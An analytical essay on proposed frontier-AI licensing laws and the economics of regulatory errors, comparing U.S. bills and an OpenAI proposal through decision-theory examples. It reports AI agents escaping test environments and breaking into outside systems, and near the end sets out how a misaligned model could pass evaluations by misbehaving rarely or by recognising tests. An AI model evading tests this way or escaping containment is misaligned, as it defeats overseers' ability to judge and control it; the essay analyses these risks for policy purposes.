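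Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an earlier scheme in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers of the most powerful models would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). The bill sets no pass mark, and its stated purpose is to give Congress data for later regulation.

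The table compares the bills with a proposal from OpenAI.

| Proposal | Who must make the case | If the reviewer runs out of time | Standard | Who can appeal | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developer, to get approval | Model waits | Regulator's approval | Developer, under general administrative law | False rejection |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer, to meet standards; government, to block | Model waits if release depends on finished tests | Federal safety standards | Developer; sponsors promise due process | False rejection, less strongly |
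| FRONTIER Act (July) | Government, to stop a model | Model ships; emergency orders lapse | Imminent catastrophic risk | Developer, at a hearing and then in court | False approval |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Nobody; developer must only take part | Developer that has cooperated may ship | No pass mark | Developer, mainly against fines | False approval |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody; CAISI only advises | Model ships | None that can block release | No refusal to appeal against | False approval |

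The revised FRONTIER Act belongs near the July version, since it too has no general requirement for approval before release.

### Who has to prove what

A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) puts it on the government. When tests are poor, the side with the burden will usually lose, so where the burden falls may matter more than anything the evaluators find.

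The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

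The bill requires less evidence for a short pause than for a long one. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but it would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty because it limits how long a false rejection can last.

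Under the bill, information that a model provides does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already get it from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, so a developer could not claim this exclusion by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answer. This guards against the moving baseline in the industry's scale for grading jailbreaks.

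The largest developers would have to hire a verification organisation to assess them continuously. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Sexton warns that these organisations could become rubber stamps because the companies they assess would pay them.

The July bill has a partial remedy. A verification organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The listed grounds for losing a licence do not include raising too many false alarms, so a verifier worried about its licence would be too strict. But being too lenient to keep a client is the more likely problem, because the client pays every year and a catastrophe may never happen.

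### When the reviewer runs out of time

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, within a deadline fixed by law. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could deploy "without penalty". Even if it finished in time, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model.

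The default in OpenAI's proposal resembles the one in the 1938 drug law, which allowed a new drug to be sold after 60 days unless the FDA acted. But the FDA could refuse a drug or restart the clock, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. Under OpenAI's proposal, a model would be released if the government lacked the staff to review it in time.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on the proposal, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to want a single government censor controlling releases. It would also be unfair to hold a model back indefinitely because Congress had not paid for enough reviewers.

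The example of 1,000 applicants shows what such a default could do if Congress attached it to a real licence. With a strong test, and with a false approval counted as 50 times as bad as a false rejection, the best policy caused a loss of 199 units, compared with 950 for refusing everyone and 2,500 for approving everyone. If the reviewer reaches only half the applicants, chosen at random, and the rest go on sale automatically, the loss rises to about 1,350, which is worse than refusing everyone. The loss equals that of refusing everyone when about a third of applicants go on sale without a review.

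At a cost ratio of 10, the same default is much less damaging. If half the applicants go unreviewed, the loss is about 295 units, compared with 500 for approving everyone and 950 for refusing everyone. Automatic approval is therefore reasonable for products that can do only moderate harm, whereas the bills address catastrophic harm.

The half of the models that went unreviewed might also not be random, because a developer with a doubtful model would have a reason to submit it when the reviewer was busiest.

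Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. That would help when several companies submitted models in the same month. But if models kept arriving faster than CAISI could evaluate them, the queue would grow until the extensions ran out too.

Under the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, a safe model waits along with the dangerous ones if nobody finishes the review, as thousands of medical devices did under Europe's new rules. A deadline without automatic approval could limit the wait, but evidence on drug review deadlines suggests that rushed reviewers may make more false approvals.

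Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers could release a model without waiting for a verifier's verdict. If the secretary stopped a model with a provisional order but could not complete the case for a final order within 45 days, the provisional order would lapse, and the secretary could not issue another without materially different facts. This protects companies from repeated temporary bans, but 45 days is a short time to investigate a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

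### What a model has to achieve

Verifiers under the July FRONTIER Act would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test is close to the comparison of expected harms behind the decision threshold, and in principle it favours neither false approvals nor false rejections.

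In practice the test could favour false approval. Suppose a developer expects its model to produce $20 billion of benefits, and the worst plausible accident would cost $100 billion. The test would allow a 20% chance of the accident. The benefits need only be expected, whereas a drug company has to demonstrate its product's benefit in trials.

The definition also appears to count all of a model's benefits, including those that an older, safer model already provides. If the older model would provide $18 billion of the $20 billion, the new one adds only $2 billion, and the tolerable risk falls from 20% to 2%. Regulators should count only the added benefit, because the older model would still be available if they refused the new one.

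Sexton's more basic objection is that neither the July bill nor the earlier draft it grew out of, the Great American AI Act, requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. Even if a verifier knew that a company's precautions were inadequate, the model could still go on sale unless the secretary found that catastrophe was imminent. A model that is moderately likely to cause a disaster within a few years might never meet that condition.

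The SAFE AI Act would fill this gap with federal standards, which would still have to be written. Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A strict standard based on a poor measure would mostly produce false rejections, and a vague one would leave the decision to whoever was commerce secretary.

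AI companies disagree about how much power the government should have. Khan describes a framework that Anthropic published in June, under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

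### Who can challenge the decision

A developer that received a provisional order under the July FRONTIER Act would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, show the developer the information behind the order, and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supported it. Courts generally could not intervene until the secretary issued a final order.

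Fable 5's shutdown lasted just over 18 days, so it could have begun and ended under a provisional order without a court reviewing it. But Anthropic would have received written reasons, a description of any fix that would end the order and a chance to contest the evidence, which is considerably more protection than it had with a phone call and a 90-minute deadline.

*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes this procedure as the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would not necessarily have prevented the June order, because the government justified its export controls partly by the danger of foreign military use. A future administration could give the same reason to avoid the new procedure.

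The bill would give developers a right to a hearing, but if the secretary chose not to act on a model, people who thought it was too dangerous would have no such right. Appeals of this kind can correct false rejections but not false approvals, and they give officials a reason to avoid refusals that a company might overturn.

State laws are a separate check on false approvals. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed up to then, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful overall. Khan worries that Congress could override state laws years before CAISI had working methods to replace them.

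The three main bills now leave stronger state laws in place. A Senate draft reported in September would have overridden those laws and given the government power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Where the gate stands

A release licence controls what a company may offer to customers. In several of the most alarming incidents of 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems before release, during testing or internal use. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-wrote the SAFE AI Act, cited models that "break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied groups asked for independent examination of models before internal as well as external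 deployment (ARI, 2026).

A release licence would have done little to prevent Mythos 5's attacks on real targets during the British hacking test. Anthropic had already released the model to selected partners. The test ran without the usual safeguards, so approving the version with safeguards would not have made the test safer. A licence that required more tests of this kind could lead to more accidents.

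The July FRONTIER Act partly covers internal use of models. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and report catastrophic risks from that use. The secretary could also issue emergency orders to stop development or internal use. But the bill does not count giving a model to an outside evaluator as deployment. That is sensible because a developer needs test results before it can report on a model's risks, though it leaves the safety of the test itself to other rules.

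OpenAI's blueprint proposes a duty to report critical safety incidents, but only those that involve deployed models. For powerful models in internal use, it proposes periodic outside assessments. These might reveal a pattern of misconduct, but a report within days of each incident would give other companies a better chance to protect themselves.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest by requiring tests before internal as well as external deployment. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what they put into development, and to keep meaningful human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research.

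A growth limit does not require anyone to tell safe models from dangerous ones, so it can be used even when tests can barely do so. But it also refuses every model above the limit, including safe ones. The case for it depends on whether the slower pace gives evaluators time to develop better tests, since otherwise they will face the same decision later.

If a licence were required before training, the regulator would have no model to test and would have to rely on the developer's plans and record. A regulator who tried to predict the finished model's dangers from these would probably approve nearly everything or refuse nearly everything.

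An early approval step works better if it checks something that inspectors can already judge. For example, a company must send the FDA its plans before it first gives a new drug to people, and may usually begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The FDA does not yet know whether the drug works, but it can check the dose and the protection for volunteers. Similarly, an AI regulator that does not understand a model's goals could still check whether the test network is sealed off, whether someone is monitoring the agent and whether they can stop it.

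Two smaller bills would help after a model has been approved for release, or while it is still inside the company. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. A fast shutdown reduces the harm from a false approval, but it cannot recover data that an agent has already stolen.

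The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track to what extent AI systems develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This monitoring could give a later regulator better evidence, though it would not stop a dangerous project by itself.

### Europe's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act does not require a licence to release a frontier model either. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

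The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exemption may cover the tests in which agents escaped in the 2026 incidents. It does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

A developer whose agent escaped from a simulation could argue that it never intended to test the agent in the real world. The Commission could answer that the agent broke into a real company's computers, and that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to address risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them.

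The wording of the definition supports the companies, but the Commission can point to the duty to manage development risks. The exemption is weakest when the model is already on sale in the EU, because it covers only work done before the model goes on sale. Although a stolen password does the same harm whether or not the agent was for sale, the companies have a serious argument when the model is unreleased.

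### The reviewer's staff and money

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic reviews. He wants at least $100 million a year, as the Great American AI Act would have provided. The July FRONTIER Act dropped that funding. It gave most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. But it authorised no budget for the office and no special power to pay technical experts more than the usual government salary.

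The July bill's top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, puts the number of such companies at roughly five. That number is manageable, but each company releases many models. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, or about one every two and a half months. If all five companies kept up that pace, the reviewer would receive about 24 models a year.

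| | Current CAISI budget | Proposed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Total a year | $15 million | $100 million |
| Available for each of 24 models | $0.6 million | $4.2 million |
| Share of five top-tier companies' minimum AI spending | 0.09% | 0.6% |

The larger budget would provide about as much for each model as a drug company pays the FDA to review one application. However, drug companies pay for their own trials, while CAISI would run many of the tests itself.

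More funding alone might make a basic review possible. If ten specialists spent two months on each model, reviewing 24 models a year would take 40 full-time staff. At $500,000 a person, including overheads, this would cost $20 million, which is more than CAISI's current budget but a fifth of the proposed one. Testing models before internal deployment would add to the work, since companies use versions that they never release.

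Recruiting those 40 people may be harder than paying them. Khan thinks the main constraint is scarce expertise, because the government competes for experts with the companies it would review. Many qualified candidates would come from those companies and might hope to return. Conflict-of-interest rules would help, but strict ones would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

Private verifiers would have to recruit from the same pool. Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist, and suggests that with only about five companies to assess, a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Demand for auditors is already growing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

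Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. The delay would give CAISI time to recruit people and develop tests. At its recent pace, Anthropic alone would release about seven more versions of Fable before the main rules applied.

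## Ways to reduce one error without raising the other

Recruiting experts and developing better tests take years. In the meantime, a regulator can be stricter or more lenient with the tests it has, but that only trades one error for the other. To reduce one without raising the other, the regulator needs more information, which it can get from extra reviewers, from what applicants already know about their products, or from watching a product in limited use.

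### Several reviewers

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of combining the judgements of people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a "hierarchy" a project needs everyone's approval, and in a "polyarchy" one approval is enough.

Suppose each reviewer approves 20% of dangerous products and rejects 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers must both approve, false approvals fall to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but a safe product is approved only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so false rejections rise to 19%. If either reviewer's approval is enough, false rejections fall to 1% and false approvals rise to 36%. The FDA's usual demand for two successful trials resembles the first rule, and a right of appeal to a fresh reviewer resembles the second.

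Two people who only vote can't reduce both errors, but a larger committee can. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the same economists studied committees that accept a project if at least k of their n members do. If each member approves with probability p, the chance that the committee approves is

**Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n**

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 50 of them dangerous, in which a false rejection costs 1 unit and a false approval costs 10 or 50.

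| Approvals needed | False approvals | False rejections | Loss at a cost ratio of 10 | Loss at a cost ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 10% | 195 | 595 |
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 19% | 201 | 281 |
| 1 of 2 | 36% | 1% | 190 | 910 |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 2.8% | 79 | 287 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 37 | 153 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% | 81 | 94 |

A majority vote of three reviewers produces fewer false approvals and fewer false rejections than a single reviewer, and a majority vote of five produces fewer still. The committee's decision threshold is the number of approvals it requires. When false approvals become five times as harmful, the best threshold for five reviewers rises from three approvals to four.

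Sah and Stiglitz conclude that only the cost of evaluation stops an organisation from deciding perfectly, since it could otherwise keep adding members. They also assume that members share only their verdicts. If reviewers share their evidence too, fewer of them can achieve the same accuracy. Each reviewer in the example has a discriminating power of about 2.1. Averaging two reviewers' independent scores raises it to 3.0, which is enough to cut both error rates to about 7%.

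### Shared blind spots

These gains shrink if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose one dangerous product in ten has a fault that none of their tests can detect, so everyone approves it. If each reviewer's false approval rate is still 20%, requiring two approvals lowers it only to 11%, and even requiring a hundred could not lower it below 10%. This could happen if an AI model recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, or if all the reviewers relied on a misleading report from the developer.

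Language models can grade other models' work cheaply, which makes large panels tempting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

**k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)**

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

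The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the models' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, and fewer than one question would be expected to fool all nine. In fact, all nine were wrong on 51 questions. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable, because the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the sentences are ambiguous.

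Using better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a limit on how much independent evidence a panel can provide if its members' errors are positively correlated.

A regulator should look for reviewers who work differently, even if some of them are less skilled. If a reviewer has a discriminating power of 2.1, adding an equally good colleague whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first reviewer's raises the combined power to only 2.2. Adding a much weaker colleague, with a power of 1 but unrelated errors, raises it to 2.3. For frontier models, this favours combining behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internals or the developer's incident logs over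 paying two teams to run similar tests.

### Making dangerous products unprofitable to submit

Companies often know things about their products that the regulator doesn't, and the cost of applying can make them act on that knowledge. A company that cares only about profit will submit a bad product if its chance of passing, q, times the profit from approval, Π, exceeds the cost of applying, C. The regulator can deter it by ensuring that

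**q ≤ C / Π**

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) showed that setting the false approval rate equal to this ratio gives a cautious regulator the best protection in the worst case. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) put the ratio at about 15% for an average final-stage drug trial, so the customary 2.5% is much stricter than deterrence alone requires for an average drug.

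The cost of a trial can deter companies from testing drugs they know are useless, but not if approval is profitable enough. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a $10 million trial that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of useful ones. If approval brings $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million and does not run the trial, so every approved drug works. If approval brings $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. With 20 useless drugs for every useful one, 56% of the drugs approved after the same trial would then be useless.

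To deter a company from submitting a useless drug, the regulator could cut the drug's chance of passing to 1%, but with the same trial this would raise false rejections from 20% to about 44%. Raising the cost of applying works better. If applying cost $150 million and approval were worth $1 billion, the regulator could let useless drugs pass 15% of the time, and a company would still not gain on average by submitting one. False rejections would fall to about 7%, and false approvals would also fall because companies with useless drugs would not apply.

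However, a $150 million fee would also keep out small companies with good drugs, and the regulator would have to guess the profit. Bates and colleagues estimate that under the FDA's usual two-trial standard, with $50 million of trial costs, a company would lose an average of $44 million by submitting a useless drug that would be worth $10 billion if approved. If the drug were worth $100 billion, the company would gain an average of $13 million. If the FDA accepted a success in either of two trials, as it did with aducanumab, the company would gain an average of $444 million even on the $10 billion drug. These estimates exaggerate the temptation because they leave out damage to the company's reputation and the chance of a later withdrawal. They are still evidence against a threshold as lax as Montazerhodjat and Lo's 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which would deter bluffing only if a trial cost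 more than a quarter of the expected profit.

Real companies are also unsure whether their drugs work. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) shows that the regulator's error rate depends on what companies know beforehand and how much risk they will accept. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) assume that applicants have private beliefs rather than certainty. They find that the errors change in a predictable direction on each side of a critical threshold, which a regulator can compute. They checked the model against public data on drug approvals.

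### Cheap tests and repeated attempts

Frontier models are a much harder case because the developer has already paid for training by the time it applies, so only the cost of the review and the delay can deter it. If these come to $10 million and approval is worth $5 billion, a dangerous model's chance of passing must be at most 0.2% to deter the developer. A regulator that met this limit with a strong test (d = 3) would refuse about 45% of safe models. With a weak test (d = 0.5), it would refuse 99%.

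Repeated attempts make this worse only if they are cheap, because a developer who pays the full cost each time faces the same calculation on every attempt. If retries are free, ten independent attempts with a 0.2% chance of success each give about a 2% chance overall, so the limit has to apply to all the attempts combined. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, reach the same conclusion about studies that test several claims at once. The standard for each claim should be stricter if testing more claims costs nothing extra, but needs no correction if costs rise in proportion to the number of claims.

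deVadoss examines a regulator who halves the permitted chance of a wrong certification at each attempt, for instance from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. After enough attempts, even a good system can pass only with a spotless audit, and eventually it cannot pass at all. Under an alternative rule, a company earns back some of its allowance whenever it passes. This limits roughly what share of certified systems are unacceptable, but not the chance that at least one is. That may be good enough for chatbots that give poor advice, but not for a model that could cause a catastrophe. Either allowance should belong to the company and not the product, or a developer could reset it by giving the model a new name.

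Penalties after approval can deter companies from submitting bad products more than fees do. Suppose a fault is discovered with probability r and the company then pays F. Submitting a bad product is profitable only if q(Π − rF) exceeds C, where q is the chance that it is approved, Π is the profit from approval and C is the cost of applying. If the expected penalty rF is larger than the profit, submitting is never profitable, however weak the test. With a $5 billion profit and a 50% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion. Joshua Gans finds in an economic model that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. But liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

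All of these incentives act only on what the developer knows, which is their biggest limit. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a higher fee would not have made him hold the plane back. Similarly, a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe will submit it.

The model may also behave strategically. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which a misaligned AI system gains nothing if the evaluator refuses to deploy it, and gains 1 if it takes its preferred action after deployment. If the system can't distinguish tests from real use, it must behave the same way in both. If it misbehaves with probability x each time and must first pass n tests, its expected gain is x(1 − x)ⁿ, which is largest when x = 1/(n + 1). With 99 tests, the system maximises its expected gain by misbehaving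 only 1% of the time. Adding tests reduces misbehaviour in this way only if the system can't recognise them.

### What the licence asks for, and from whom

The content of a rule can also make good screening impossible. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that to deter every provider that breaks a rule while keeping every provider that follows it, a regulator who sees only a model's outputs needs a rule under which any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

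Checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires diagnostic software to be right at least 80% of the time for men and at least 80% of the time for women. One model scores 95% for men and 70% for women, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A service that picks one of them at random for each patient scores 82.5% for both sexes and passes, though nobody has built a better model. If the regulator blocks such mixtures, it must also refuse a single model that scores 82.5% for everyone, because the two produce the same evidence. A rule about average accuracy avoids this problem but allows a model to do badly for one group.

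The proof assumes that providers know how their models perform and care only about expected profit. These assumptions fit diagnostic software better than a frontier model, whose developer may not know what it can do.

It also matters which company has to meet the rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular market. Regulating only the second company made the product less safe than no regulation in two of three example markets, while regulating only the first made it slightly safer in all three. This is probably because a weak rule for the second company lets the first leave the safety work to it. The markets are hypothetical, but the result suggests that licensing only the applications built on frontier models could make them less safe.

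### Approving in stages

A regulator can also gather evidence gradually and act on it as it arrives. But it cannot keep repeating an ordinary significance test, because each repetition gives a useless product another chance to pass. If there is no effect, a researcher who tests the accumulated data at the 5% level after each of five equal batches will get a significant result at least once about 14% of the time.

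In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in which the researcher calculates, after each observation, how many times more likely the data are if a drug works than if it doesn't. To match the error rates of a conventional drug trial (2.5% false approvals and 20% false rejections), the trial stops in the drug's favour when this ratio reaches 32 and against it when the ratio falls to about one-fifth. On average it needs about 37% as many patients as a fixed-size trial if the drug is useless, and 63% if it works. A regulator can use the saving to decide sooner, or run a longer trial and reduce both errors.

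*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) combines sequential evidence with the incentive condition. In one version of the scheme, a company pays once to enter, and the regulator lets it earn more as the evidence grows. The chance that a useless product's evidence ever reaches a ratio of *a* is at most 1/*a*, however long the company keeps trying. Permission to earn an amount *r* at that point is therefore worth at most *r*/*a* to a company with a useless product. The regulator deters such companies by keeping the sum of these values at or below the entry cost.

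For example, if entry costs $10 million, the regulator could let a company earn $100 million from a limited release at a ratio of 20, and a further $1 billion from a full release at a ratio of 200. A company with a useless product would expect to earn at most $5 million from each permission. Unlike accelerated approval of drugs, this scheme does not depend on the regulator withdrawing a permission later.

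This method requires calculating the ratio. Drug trials provide the figures to do so, but nobody knows how often a hidden dangerous tendency in a frontier model would show itself in a month of limited use, so nobody can say how much a month without incidents should count in the model's favour. The trusted partners using the model during that month are also unlikely to try what a criminal would.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

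Suppose evaluators cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones at all, 5% of models are dangerous, and a false approval causes 50 units of harm while a false rejection causes 1. Approving a model then has an expected loss of 2.5 units (0.05 × 50) and refusing it a loss of 0.95 (0.95 × 1), so the regulator should refuse. If the regulator could detect the danger and withdraw the model after only a fifth of the harm had occurred, the expected loss from approving would fall to 0.5, and it should approve. Approval has the lower expected loss whenever withdrawal limits the harm to less than 38% of the full amount.

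A developer can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Withdrawal limits harm that builds up slowly and is noticed, but not harm from a model that helps someone make a weapon in its first week. Nobody can recall published weights, so the full 2.5 units apply to them.

Waiting can be valuable in that case. Suppose a year of hosted use, with safeguards that prevent serious harm in the meantime, would expose four-fifths of the dangerous models, and the delay would forfeit a tenth of the benefit of publishing the safe ones. Publishing only the models not found dangerous during that year would cause a loss of about 0.6 units, compared with 2.5 for publishing all of them immediately and 0.95 for never publishing any.

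Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study this problem for a technology that spreads through many industries while society learns about its risks. They find that the best rate of adoption is gradual and usually accelerates over time. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when technical progress is faster. Companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. They also find that a uniform rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough, which favours tighter limits where the potential damage is greatest.

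Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish what society learns by using a technology from what it learns just by waiting. In their model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares too little about harm, or gains too much from success, and nobody can reverse an expansion. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how fast the technology can expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company can still expand more slowly than the cap allows, which it may do because it has bad news that the regulator lacks. But the regulator has to calculate the cap from its own estimates of the benefits and dangers, and experts on frontier AI disagree about both. It also has to choose how to measure expansion, and measures based on the number of users, the computing power or the model's abilities could give different results.

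Developers have their own reasons to be careful with steps they can't take back. *Real Option AI* (2025) models a lab's release decisions and concludes that small updates should be frequent and major changes of direction rare. But the model is about the lab's own interests, and a lab may ignore much of the harm to others.

### Whom a delay holds back

Holding back a model's weights also delays people who would use them for defence. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute through theft, copying or a foreign release, and that ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute anyway, so publishing the weights at the start would give access to the remaining 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders.

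Publication may still be the worse choice, because amateur criminals, who have little chance of finding a substitute, would gain the most from it, and the release would be permanent. Commey compares hosted access, early access for defenders and two kinds of open release, and each is best under some assumptions. The acquisition times are also assumed, so the model is more useful for showing what a regulator should measure than for choosing a policy.

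In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) favour giving defenders early access to better models. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and exploit it. The attacker stays ahead whether a better model is released to both at once or withheld from both, but early access gives defenders a temporary lead. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview before any public release. However, Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models, and they assume that attackers stay a generation behind until the public release.

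Commey allows for attackers who catch up sooner. If defenders finish their work at a rate of μ a year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, the chance that a defender finishes before both the attackers' breakthrough and a public release after τ years is

**μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))**

If attackers find a substitute at Commey's rate and defenders need three months on average, a 90-day head start gives a defender a 57% chance of finishing in time. The 12 days between GPT-5.6's restricted and general releases would give a 12% chance. Even an unlimited head start would give only an 81% chance, because some attackers would find a substitute first.
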